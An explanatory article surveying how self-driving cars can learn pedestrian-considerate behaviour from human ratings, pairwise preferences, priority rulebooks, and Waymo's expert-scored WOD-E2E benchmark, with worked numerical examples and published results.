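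Asking about speed, position and steering separately helps only if people can judge each one independently. The most extreme speed ratings at Warwick went to cars that never headed for their destination or that barely left the direct path. Some students seem to have rated the route when asked about speed.

*Human-Actor Human-Critic* distinguishes feedback that gives a direction, such as "brake earlier", from feedback that gives only a distance, such as a rating of −2. From the −2, an engineer can judge roughly how far the car was from acceptable, but not which way to move. An engineer with only distances must try several changes and see which of them raise the ratings. The Warwick software skipped this search and used the rating itself to determine the change.

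One way to locate the fault is to collect feedback on single actions. In TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer encourages or discourages an agent's actions in particular situations. *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (2019) applied a similar idea to driving. People scored a car's actions on a continuous scale, and a network learned from camera images to repeat the good ones and avoid the bad ones. This network followed a lane better than one that had learned from the good actions alone. *Comfort Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning with In-Situ Human Feedback* (2022) used feedback from passengers during the ride to adapt how a car speeds up and slows down.

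Scoring single actions works well for lane-keeping, where each action can be judged more or less by itself. A considerate stop takes several seconds, which makes its individual actions harder to score. Early braking may look pointless until the pedestrian steps out, and a rater who needs half a second to react may score the wrong action.

A second way is to rate whole clips and let an algorithm share out the blame. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model, a network that predicts a reward for every action in every situation. They add up its predictions over a clip and rescale the total to a number R between 0 and 1. They then divide this range into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", with boundaries B₀, B₁ and so on, and calculate the probability that a person would put the clip in class i:

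probability of class i ∝ exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)]

The number k reflects how consistent the raters are. With boundaries at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 and k = 30, a clip with an R of 0.5 has a 93% chance of being rated "neutral" and about a 3% chance of being rated "bad". If the person answered "bad", training lowers the rewards of the actions in that clip, which makes that rating more likely.

The model needs ratings of more than one clip to identify which action caused a bad rating. Suppose two clips begin with the same fast approach. In one, the car then stops, and people rate the clip good. In the other, it passes close to the pedestrian, and people rate the clip bad. The approach adds the same amount to each clip's total reward, so the model can fit both ratings only by giving the close pass a lower reward than the stop. This fails if every fast approach in the data ends in a close pass, because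 the model can't tell which of the two actions lowered the rating.

White and colleagues also set the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater assigned to it. A rater who calls most clips bad therefore gets a wide "bad" class. Under the Warwick rule, every −1 counted the same, although the researchers knew that one student's neutral might be another's −1.

White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people, who taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip by rating clips of one or two seconds. The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, and the robots learned at least as well as robots trained on choices between two clips. Short clips make it easier to tell which action earned a rating, though two seconds is hardly enough to show how a car treats somebody at a crossing. In a separate test, where one of the researchers did the rating, three to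 seven rating classes worked better than two or eight.

A newer method needs no boundaries at all. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the ratings. They take one clip from each class, rank the clips by the reward that the model predicts, and compute

error = average of (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose a rater gives driving on a 0, slowing down a 1 and stopping a 2, while the model ranks slowing down lowest (0), driving on next (1) and stopping highest (2). The errors are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. Training changes the reward model until its ranks match the rater's. The calculation doesn't depend on how much better a 1 is than a 0, and raters can add or merge classes when their standards shift.

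Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if raters make no mistakes, a reward function minimises this error exactly when it puts clips from different classes in the same order as the rater did. Many reward functions can meet this condition for the rated drives and still score a new drive differently. In a test with eight people, who chose to use between 4 and 12 classes, simulated robots learned faster with their method than with that of White and colleagues.

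Both methods turn ratings into a reward and then stop using the rated clips. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the clips to adjust the policy directly, pushing it further from the behavior in lower-rated clips. The policy still has to learn what to do instead.

Researchers can ask people what was wrong. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two clips of a racing game and added a safety reason if there was one, for instance that the car had driven onto the grass. A choice with a safety reason gets the full weight of 1, whereas an ordinary choice might get 0.75. The reasons made the cars significantly safer or improved the kind of safety the user cared about, but sometimes worsened performance or another kind of safety. At Warwick, a box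 for "it came too close to me" would have recorded a complaint that none of the three scales covered.

### Crossing studies since Warwick

*Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Warwick procedure and avoids its worst weakness. In virtual reality, 37 people crossed a two-lane road in up to 20 rounds and each time rated the car's signals for safety, trust, mental effort and other qualities. An algorithm chose the next design by varying the colour, size, position and blinking of a light on the front of the car and the loudness of a voice that announced "Stopping".

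The algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model of how ratings depend on the design. It first showed everyone the same five designs to get varied ratings. In each later round, it balanced trying designs similar to those the person had liked against trying designs with little rating data. It used all of a person's earlier ratings, so one good rating could not send the person back to a bad design. Over the rounds, perceived safety rose, while mental effort and the time people took to start crossing fell. Colley and colleagues did not include a group that saw randomly chosen designs either, and they say that greater exposure most likely contributed to the rise in perceived safety.

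They tuned only the signals, and the car stopped in the same way each time. One participant wrote, "Not sure when the automated car decides it wants to stop." Changing the signals' colour could not fully remove that uncertainty. The same optimiser could also adjust how early a car brakes if its designers included braking among its settings.

Reward functions also need a term for the person outside the car, and researchers have tried several. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) includes in its reward the social value orientation described earlier, the angle that balances one's own payoff against another's. Changing the angle produced cars that ranged from aggressive to considerate at a crossing. The designers chose the angle themselves, but pedestrians' ratings could set it instead, with a low rating shifting it to give more weight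 to the pedestrian's payoff.

Pedestrians' behavior at a crossing could supplement their ratings. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), volunteers make 20 crossings in front of a real self-driving vehicle that either lets them pass or tries to go first. After each crossing, the experimenter moves the vehicle's starting point according to who won. The volunteers don't give any ratings. The Warwick team recorded both movements and ratings, and found no sign that students moved more confidently around cars they rated as safe.

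Pedestrians can also give high ratings to cars that leave them less room. In *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making*, Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025) had 25 pedestrians encounter simulated cars run by three ready-made controllers. Two controllers predicted whether the person meant to cross and adapted to it, and the third was cautious and did not adapt. Participants tended to rate the two adaptive controllers higher. Encounters with those two generally ended sooner but had smaller safety margins in time and distance. Varga and colleagues used the ratings only to compare the controllers. A car trained to raise such ratings, with no separate limit on how close it may come to people, could learn to cut those margins further.

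## Turning choices between two drives into ranked rules

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of what a rating of −1 means, but a car can't use the raters' choices directly. Engineers can use them to learn the weights in a reward function, or to test and correct a rulebook, whose top rules hold no matter how much raters like a drive that breaks them.

### From votes to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual method in 1952. It gives each drive a score and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one drive to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If drive A has score a and drive B has score b, then

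probability of preferring A = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)]

A has a 50% chance of being chosen over B when their scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 88% when A leads by 2. Researchers reverse the formula to turn votes into scores, so A's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

Suppose 100 people compare stopping at the crossing with slowing down, and 60 choose stopping. Stopping then scores ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than slowing down. Another 100 compare slowing down with driving on, and 75 choose slowing down, so it scores ln(75/25), or 1.10, higher than driving on. If driving on has a score of 0, slowing down has 1.10 and stopping about 1.50. The formula then predicts that 82% of people would prefer stopping to driving on, although nobody has compared those two.

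If people do compare them and only 70% choose stopping, no set of scores fits all three results exactly. A computer then finds the scores that make all the votes together most probable, and the resulting ranking can contradict a majority's choice between two options. Suppose ten people judge each pair. Eight prefer stopping to slowing down, eight prefer slowing down to driving on, but six prefer driving on to stopping. Stopping gets 12 of its 20 votes, slowing down 10 and driving on 8, and the fitted scores follow that order. Stopping therefore ranks above driving on, even though six of the ten people preferred driving on.

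The scores, like the comparisons they are based on, can't show whether any of the drives was good. They also combine everyone's votes into one ranking, which can hide a minority with good reason to disagree.

### Learning weights from choices

A score for each drive does not help with a drive that nobody has compared. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore calculated the score from features of the drive:

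score = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

They put this score into the same formula and learned the weights from people's choices. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, lists five features for driving: how close the car comes to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading, and how close it comes to another car. She argues that comparisons suit driving because people can demonstrate how they drive but not how they want a car to drive, and they find it hard to rate a manoeuvre numerically.

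The method works in four steps:

1. The software treats every possible set of weights as equally likely.
2. It shows a person two drives through the same scene, and the person picks one.
3. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that those weights gave to the person's choice.
4. It uses the new probabilities to design the next pair of drives, and repeats.

The software uses active learning, which means it designs each question so that the answer provides as much information as possible. It looks for the pair of drives where the person's choice is hardest to predict, because either choice will then make many sets of weights unlikely.

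Suppose the only unknown is w, the weight on the pedestrian's unease, which could be 0.5, 1 or 2. With the hypothetical rewards given earlier for the crossing, the chances that a rater picks the first option in each question are as follows.

| Question | If w = 0.5 | If w = 1 | If w = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or drive on? | 5% | 50% | 99.8% | 51% |
| Stop or slow down? | 12% | 27% | 73% | 37% |
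| Slow down or drive on? | 27% | 73% | 99% | 66% |

The software asks the first question because its average is closest to 50%. If the rater chooses stopping, the probabilities of the three weights change from 33% each to 3%, 32% and 65%. This selection rule would also favor a pair of identical drives, because their average is exactly 50%, but the answer would be useless, so the software has to avoid such pairs.

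Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters whose weights they knew. It approached the right weights faster than both a version that didn't search for informative questions and one that chose questions from a ready-made set.

In Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, designing driving questions one at a time took 79 seconds per question, while designing ten at once took about five seconds per question. Ten people then answered 150 questions about a simple driving simulator. Most had similar preferences, and about 70 answers were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed. Of the two people who differed, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed.

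A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these two answers from a taste for brisk acceleration. It fits weights to them as to any others, so the resulting car would accept some crashes. More raters would dilute such answers, but as with a total of deducted points, small gains could still outweigh a serious fault unless the fault's weight was enormous.

### Rules in order of priority

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe an alternative called a rulebook, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a drive breaks it, with 0 meaning full compliance.

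How a rule measures violations matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule scored any speeding as 1 and none as 0, a car that had to speed for a moment would not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues instead measure how long the car stays above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy the impact transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

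Three rules are enough to rank the options at the crossing, again with hypothetical numbers.

| Rule, highest priority first | Stop | Slow down | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit nobody (energy of impact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep pedestrians at ease (points of unease) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep moving (seconds lost) | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The comparison starts with the highest-ranked rule and ends at the first rule that separates the drives. All three options tie on the first rule, and stopping wins on the second, so its six-second delay never counts. If the second and third rules changed places, driving on would win. Slowing down can't win in either order, although it was the best option when w was 1. A strict order can produce a compromise only if somebody writes it into a rule, for instance by ignoring unease of up to 2 points. Stopping and slowing down would then tie on the second rule, and slowing down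 would win on the third.

A rulebook can also leave the order of two rules open. Formally, drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more than B does, there is a higher rule that A breaks less. Without an order between unease and delay, none of the three options at the crossing ranks above another. Engineers can choose the order later, perhaps differently in each country. Censi and colleagues prove that adding an order never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. The same is true if engineers merge two rules of equal rank or add a new rule below all the others.

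Rules can also account for fault. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way around it is across a double line. The collision rule ranks above the line rule, so the car swerves. But if a vehicle is coming the other way, the car would crash on either path. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two, ranking the rule against collisions where the car is at fault above the rule against collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

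A car can learn details such as how much room to leave around an obstacle from data, which lets it adapt to local driving culture. Censi and colleagues point out that the safety rules still rank highest even if the data are malicious. But this ranking protects only what the top rules measure. If a car learned from the data that ten centimetres was enough room, it could pass a pedestrian at that distance without breaking the rule against collisions.

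### The Reasonable Crowd

The experts who write a rulebook may be wrong about what the public finds reasonable. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) at the AV company Motional tested this in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios and paired drives through the same scenario. They then showed 65 online workers videos of 1,682 pairs and asked which drive in each pair was more reasonable, collecting 40,560 judgements, or about 24 per pair. All the workers had reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test with easy pairs.

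The scenes were simple. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users didn't react to the car. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, and raters could hardly judge comfort or speed from them.

Helou and colleagues measured agreement on a pair with the formula

a = |votes for A − votes for B| / (all votes)

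Agreement, a, ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. In one pair, 10 raters chose one drive and 4 the other, so a = 6/14, or 0.43. That is fairly weak agreement, since 14 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

Experts had meanwhile written 14 rules without seeing the votes. The rules cover:

- collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians
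- collisions with vehicles
- staying on the drivable part of the road
- room for pedestrians beside the road
- room for pedestrians on the road
- slowing down visibly for a person in the car's path
- yielding to vehicles that have the right of way
- driving on the correct side
- room for parked cars
- room for vehicles on the right
- room for vehicles on the left
- room for vehicles in front
- the speed limit
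- staying in the lane

The two collision rules rank highest, with the one for vulnerable road users first. The average drive broke four of the 14 rules, and only about 4% of drives broke none, so most comparisons depended on which fault was worse.

The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer. They then compared several ways of predicting that answer from the rule violations. Logistic regression gives each rule a learned weight, much as Sadigh and colleagues weighted features. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a learned series of questions about the violations. The researchers trained both on some scenarios and tested them on others. The rulebook needed no training, but it could not rank 118 of the pairs, so a small decision tree decided those.

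| Agreement (a) | Share of votes for the winner | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Rulebook with decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
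| All pairs | | 1,682 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 78.4% |

The median rater agreed with the right answers 84.1% of the time. That comparison slightly favours the raters because their votes helped determine those answers. The gap between logistic regression and the rulebook is too small to mean much, since each result varied by two or three points between test rounds.

All three methods do little better than guessing on pairs where the raters were almost evenly split, and those pairs often have no clear answer. The bottom rows are more informative because disagreement among raters can't explain the errors there. Where at least nine in ten raters agreed, the rulebook still got about 13% of the pairs wrong, or roughly 100 pairs, and the random forest got about half as many wrong.

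### Three pairs

In one pair, the car hit a vehicle in one drive and a vulnerable road user in the other. Of 34 raters, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the drives the same way, because its top rule forbids collisions with vulnerable road users. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the vulnerable road user as more reasonable. Only about 14% of the pairs contained a collision, and in training a mistake about a collision was penalized no more than a mistake about lane position. Helou and colleagues note that they could have given the collision pairs more weight. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so a method can score several points higher than a rulebook and still make a mistake serious enough to rule it out.

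The rulebook failed on a pair in which the first drive passed much too close to a vehicle on the car's right and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 raters chose the second drive, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because staying on the correct side takes priority over leaving room on the right, however small the breach. A weighted sum can handle this case correctly. Helou and colleagues suggest that a rulebook could ignore breaches below a threshold learned from data. However, a slight increase in a breach could then take it from being ignored to outweighing every lower rule.

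The third pair showed pedestrians on a crosswalk, and 13 of 20 raters preferred one drive to the other. When the researchers examined the pair, they found that none of their 14 rules required the car to yield to a pedestrian who was crossing. The rules required it to yield to vehicles, keep its distance from people and slow down for anyone in its path, but a car could comply with all of these and still pass in front of a pedestrian if it left enough room. Reordering or reweighting the 14 rules cannot make up for the missing one. The new rule that Helou and colleagues proposed covers people who are already crossing, but not someone who is still waiting at the kerb.

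Other votes showed where the distances required by the rules needed adjusting. In one pair of drives, all 14 raters preferred the car that stayed in its lane to the one that changed lanes to leave more room for a pedestrian beside the road, so the required distance was probably too large. In another pair, both cars drove too close to a pedestrian on the road, and 33 of 34 raters preferred the one that broke the distance rule more but drove much more slowly. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance should grow more steeply with speed.

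### ScenicRules and the question of who caused the danger

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a newer rulebook on the same votes. They collected 19 rules, which people could put in more than 10³⁵ different orders, and sorted them into seven groups so that engineers need to rank only the groups. For this test they used five, from highest to lowest:

1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
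2. rules about keeping to the road and the correct side
3. rules that make traffic safer and smoother
4. rules that make the car predictable to others
5. precautions against possible future dangers

The rules leave out progress and passenger comfort because of limits in the data. Without a progress rule, no rule counts against stopping at the crossing.

This rulebook matched 80.9% of the right answers without any training, compared with 78.4% for Motional's rulebook and decision tree. Tuning the numbers inside the rules, such as the required distances, raised the match to 81.8%, close to the random forest's 82.3%. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to differences between people, since the median rater agreed with the crowd only about 84% of the time. A rulebook could still exceed 84%, because it only has to predict the crowd's combined verdict, not individual votes,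 and that verdict was close to unanimous on nearly half the pairs.

The way a rule measures a breach also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed in 69 pairs and its match fell by two points, almost as much as the difference between their rulebook and Motional's.

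Chang and colleagues then let the order of the groups vary between scenarios, with the safety-critical rules always on top. An algorithm swapped the other groups until the rulebook fitted each scenario's votes as well as it could. Agreement with the votes rose to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap and to 86.0% when any two could. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context. This is plausible, since an ambulance may have to put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should leave more room.

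The size of the gain is less certain. Four groups can be ranked in 24 orders, and each scenario has about 18 pairs, so the best order will fit the results better than a fixed order does, even if the differences are partly noise. Chang and colleagues don't describe choosing an order from some votes and testing it on others, so the figures don't show how well a tuned rulebook would handle a new street.

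In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard order of rules favoured changing lanes to keep the required distance, but most raters wanted the car to stay on course. Chang and colleagues think this was because the pedestrians had caused the breach. The algorithm accounted for the raters' preference by moving predictability above distance for the whole scenario. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should instead distinguish between breaches the car causes and breaches others cause, as Censi and colleagues had done for collisions.

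At the crossing, such a rule would treat a car that drives close to the kerb differently from one that is in its lane when a pedestrian steps up to the edge. But the votes alone can't show that raters were thinking about responsibility, since they may just have disliked the sudden lane change. Comments on each choice, which Helou and colleagues had already recommended for future studies, could have settled this.

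### Fixed priorities or learned weights

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) keeps traffic rules fixed and learns each person's preferences among the drives that obey them. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. This language gives a drive a score for each rule, positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it.

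Suppose the rule at the crossing is that, while a person is crossing, the car must stay behind the line and under a speed limit. In simplified form, the score is the smaller of two weighted margins:

score = min[w₁ × (metres from the line), w₂ × (m/s below the limit)]

| Drive | Metres from the line | m/s below the limit | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.25 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
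| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C, which crosses the line | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |

If a rater prefers A to B, the software looks for weights that put A first, as the second pair does. Because all weights are positive, they can't turn a negative score into a positive one, so C ranks last whatever the rater says.

Eight people compared 50 pairs of lawful drives at a simulated stop sign, and eight did so at a pedestrian crossing. The software learned from 35 of each person's pairs and predicted their choices in the other 15. At the crossing, it was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a Bradley–Terry model. At the stop sign, it was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 75.7%. Using fixed rules did not reduce accuracy here, although 16 sets of answers are a small sample.

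Karagulle and colleagues then used one participant's answers to rank lawful drives at the stop sign against unlawful ones. The Bradley–Terry model, trained only on lawful drives, put the lawful drive first in 40% of cases. After it was also trained on 50 pairs that included an unlawful drive, it did so in 87%. Their own method reached 100% both times, but its arithmetic guarantees that result. The Bradley–Terry results are more instructive because a model trained without violations hasn't been taught to avoid them, and companies can't stage every dangerous violation for raters to reject.

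The first version of the method tried weights at random, so it could miss the best ones. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) recasts the search as a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly, and tests this approach on robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

Fixing a rule at the top of the ranking also prevents votes from correcting it. If the rule about the correct side of the road were fixed, this method would rank the drive that all 14 of Motional's raters preferred below the one they rejected, however many more votes were collected. The fixed rules should therefore be few, and limited to those that engineers would keep even if raters voted against them, such as avoiding collisions. Distances, thresholds and the order of the lower rules are better suited to learning, because the votes exposed experts'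 mistakes there and a rater's wrong answer does less harm.

How a car treats a pedestrian who is still waiting at the kerb falls mostly in the second category. Nobody gets hurt if the car drives on, and how to rank the pedestrian's convenience against the passenger's time is a social choice. Censi and colleagues think that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules. Companies would then settle only the details the regulation leaves open.

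## Training driving models on expert scores and automated judges

Motional's raters were online workers who watched simple simulated scenes. In 2025, Waymo released a dataset in which trained experts scored possible responses to rare situations on real roads. Researchers now use these scores to train and rank driving models. Because expert scoring is slow and expensive, other researchers have trained AI models to judge drives in people's place.

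### Waymo's rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, for end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned trajectory without separate stages for detecting objects and predicting their movements. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent path and a command to go left, right or straight on, then plans the car's path for the next five seconds.

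Software searched Waymo's driving logs for unusual events, and reviewers then removed the clips that weren't unusual enough. In one trial on 6.39 million miles of logs, the software kept 6,888 miles and the reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The clips fall into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, debris and emergency vehicles.

This selection limits which norms a model can learn from the clips. The pedestrian category covers people who are hard to see as they cross, behave unexpectedly or do something unsafe around an AV. Someone waiting quietly at the kerb fits none of these descriptions, so the data probably contains few examples of ordinary courtesy at crossings.

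### How the experts score a drive

The scoring has four steps:

1. A rater watches the whole clip and marks the earliest moment when the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. An AI model proposes up to 64 trajectories from that moment, and software narrows them down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three of them. At least one must be a good response, and the other two should be different and may be worse.
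4. Each of the three starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Deductions add up, and the rater can take off more when a trajectory has several faults at once.

The best of the three trajectories always scores at least 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. But under the standard deductions, a trajectory with a single safety fault scores 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress.

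None of the five criteria covers how a pedestrian feels, so the score at the crossing depends heavily on the law. In Germany, a car would lose 2 points for driving past someone who visibly wants to cross. In Britain, where a driver may legally go on, it might lose none, and it could lose a point for excessive caution if it stopped.

Raters can also move forward through the clip and see what the other road users did next, but those road users follow the recording and do not react to the proposed trajectory. If the recorded car drove on, the pedestrian stays at the kerb, and a trajectory that stops seems to brake needlessly for somebody who never crosses. If the recorded car stopped, the pedestrian steps out, and a trajectory that drives on appears to hit a person who would have waited. Experts may allow for this, but knowing the outcome can sway people's judgement of a decision.

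*WOD-E2E* (2026), a supplement to the conference version, describes Waymo's test of how much the missing reactions matter. A simulated car followed the scored trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and the simulator measured collisions, progress, driving off the road and similar outcomes. The trajectory that Waymo's scoring ranked best was also best on these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the trajectory closest to the recorded drive. Reactions therefore don't usually change which trajectory is best for safety and progress. The listed measures do not include whether a pedestrian was left waiting.

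### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's plan will almost never match one of the three scored trajectories exactly. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives a plan credit for coming close to a trajectory that the experts scored highly:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the expert's score for the trajectory, and d measures how far the plan is from that trajectory. The value of d is the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise tolerance or the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance, whichever is larger. The full tolerances are as follows.

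| Time into the plan | Lengthwise tolerance | Sideways tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

They apply in full when the scored trajectory starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half their size below 1.4 m/s (walking pace).

A plan within both tolerances gets the expert's full score. Suppose that, at 3 seconds and full speed, a plan is 4.8 m ahead of a 10-point trajectory, with no sideways deviation. Then d is 4.8/4.0, or 1.2, and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. A plan 8 m ahead would score 1.

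In Xu and colleagues' version, software makes this calculation for all three scored trajectories and keeps the highest result. It then averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds and raises anything below 4 to 4. This floor limits the penalty for a plan that resembles none of the three. Such a plan may be reasonable even though no expert scored anything like it, but a dangerous plan gets the same 4.

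The definition on Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page is slightly different. It compares the plan with the closest scored trajectory, which may not give the highest result, and applies the floor only to plans outside the tolerances. As worded, this rule would give a 2 to a plan that closely follows a 2-point trajectory and a 4 to a plan that resembles none of the scored trajectories.

Training can go wrong when the experts leave a possible action unscored. Suppose the car approaches the crossing at 11 m/s, and the experts have given stopping a score of 10, driving on a 6, and swerving into the next lane a 4, but have not scored slowing down.

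| Plan | Distance after 3 s | Distance after 5 s | Expert's score | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 23.1 m | 27.5 m | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down | 28.1 m | 41.3 m | none | 4 |
| Drive on | 33.0 m | 55.0 m | 6 | 6 |

The slowing trajectory is about 5 m from the stopping trajectory at 3 seconds and almost 14 m from it at 5 seconds. Those errors give scores of 5.8 and 1.2, which average 3.5, and the floor raises this to 4. Slowing down, the compromise, scores lower than driving on only because no expert happened to pick a similar trajectory.

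The tolerances can also be too generous. A plan that stops 7 m past the stopping point rated 10 can still score 10, even if that puts the car on the crossing. Waymo made the lengthwise tolerance wide because distance is hard to judge from camera images.

### Poutine and AutoVLA

Waymo published the experts' scores for the 479 validation clips but kept those for the 1,505 test clips hidden. The other 2,037 clips are for training and have no scores. Waymo (2025) ran its first challenge for end-to-end models from 31 March to 22 May. Research teams submitted plans for the test clips, and Waymo ranked them by RFS.

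*Poutine* took first place. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) started from a vision-language model, an AI model that works with both images and text. They first trained it to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo's data. A larger model had written captions for many of these scenes, explaining why the driver acted as they did.

Rowe and colleagues then used the 479 scored clips for reinforcement learning. For each clip, the model produced eight plans, and software calculated a reward for each from its RFS, plus a reward for writing the plan in the right format. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each plan with the others in its group:

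advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model produces four plans for the crossing.

| Plan | RFS | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | +1.63 |
| Drive on | 6 | 0 |
| Slow down | 4 | −0.82 |
| Speed up | 4 | −0.82 |

The model learns to stop, as the experts wanted, but it also learns to avoid slowing down just as strongly as it learns to avoid speeding up. If every plan for a clip gets the minimum reward, the model learns nothing from that clip because the rewards are all equal.

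Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a trivial difference in lane position count as much as the difference between stopping for a pedestrian and not stopping. In a group of two plans that score 8.0 and 8.1, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for two plans that score 4 and 10. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, left out the division. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans by written rules, reinforcement learning then improved their model's score by 11.68%, compared with 0.67% with standard GRPO. Their model reached 7.709 on Waymo's test after training on about 450 scored examples.

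Poutine scored 7.986 on the test. AutoVLA, which another team built on the same family of vision-language models, scored 7.556. AutoVLA's team also used GRPO but rewarded plans for staying close to the recorded drive. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA, mainly because Poutine's reward was the expert-based score.

The comparison is weak evidence about the two rewards, because the models also learned from different driving data and captions. Poutine scored 7.91 before any reinforcement learning, so about 0.35 of its 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA existed before it trained on the experts' scores. HMVLM, a third model from the same family, had no reinforcement learning and scored 7.736, higher than AutoVLA. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same data, each with a different one of the two rewards.

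Poutine shows that a few hundred expert scores can raise the RFS on new clips by about 0.08. Because the RFS was both the reward and the test, this gain alone doesn't show that the car would drive better in any other respect.

### The best results in late 2026

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards are still open. These are some of the highest published scores on the hidden test, with Poutine and AutoVLA for comparison.

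| Model | RFS | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with added controller | 8.135 | Controller trained on expert scores |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | Imitation, with a ranking part trained on expert scores |
| DriveMA | 8.079 | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
| NTR (several models combined) | 8.046 | Imitation |
| RAP (several models combined) | 8.043 | Imitation |
| Poutine | 7.986 | Imitation, then expert scores as reward |
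| AutoVLA | 7.556 | Imitation, then closeness to the recorded drive as reward |

The top result comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Alpamayo 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it plans, and the reasoning is sometimes wrong. Seo and Joa left that model unchanged and added a small controller, trained on 120 of the scored frames, that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the plan at each of ten steps.

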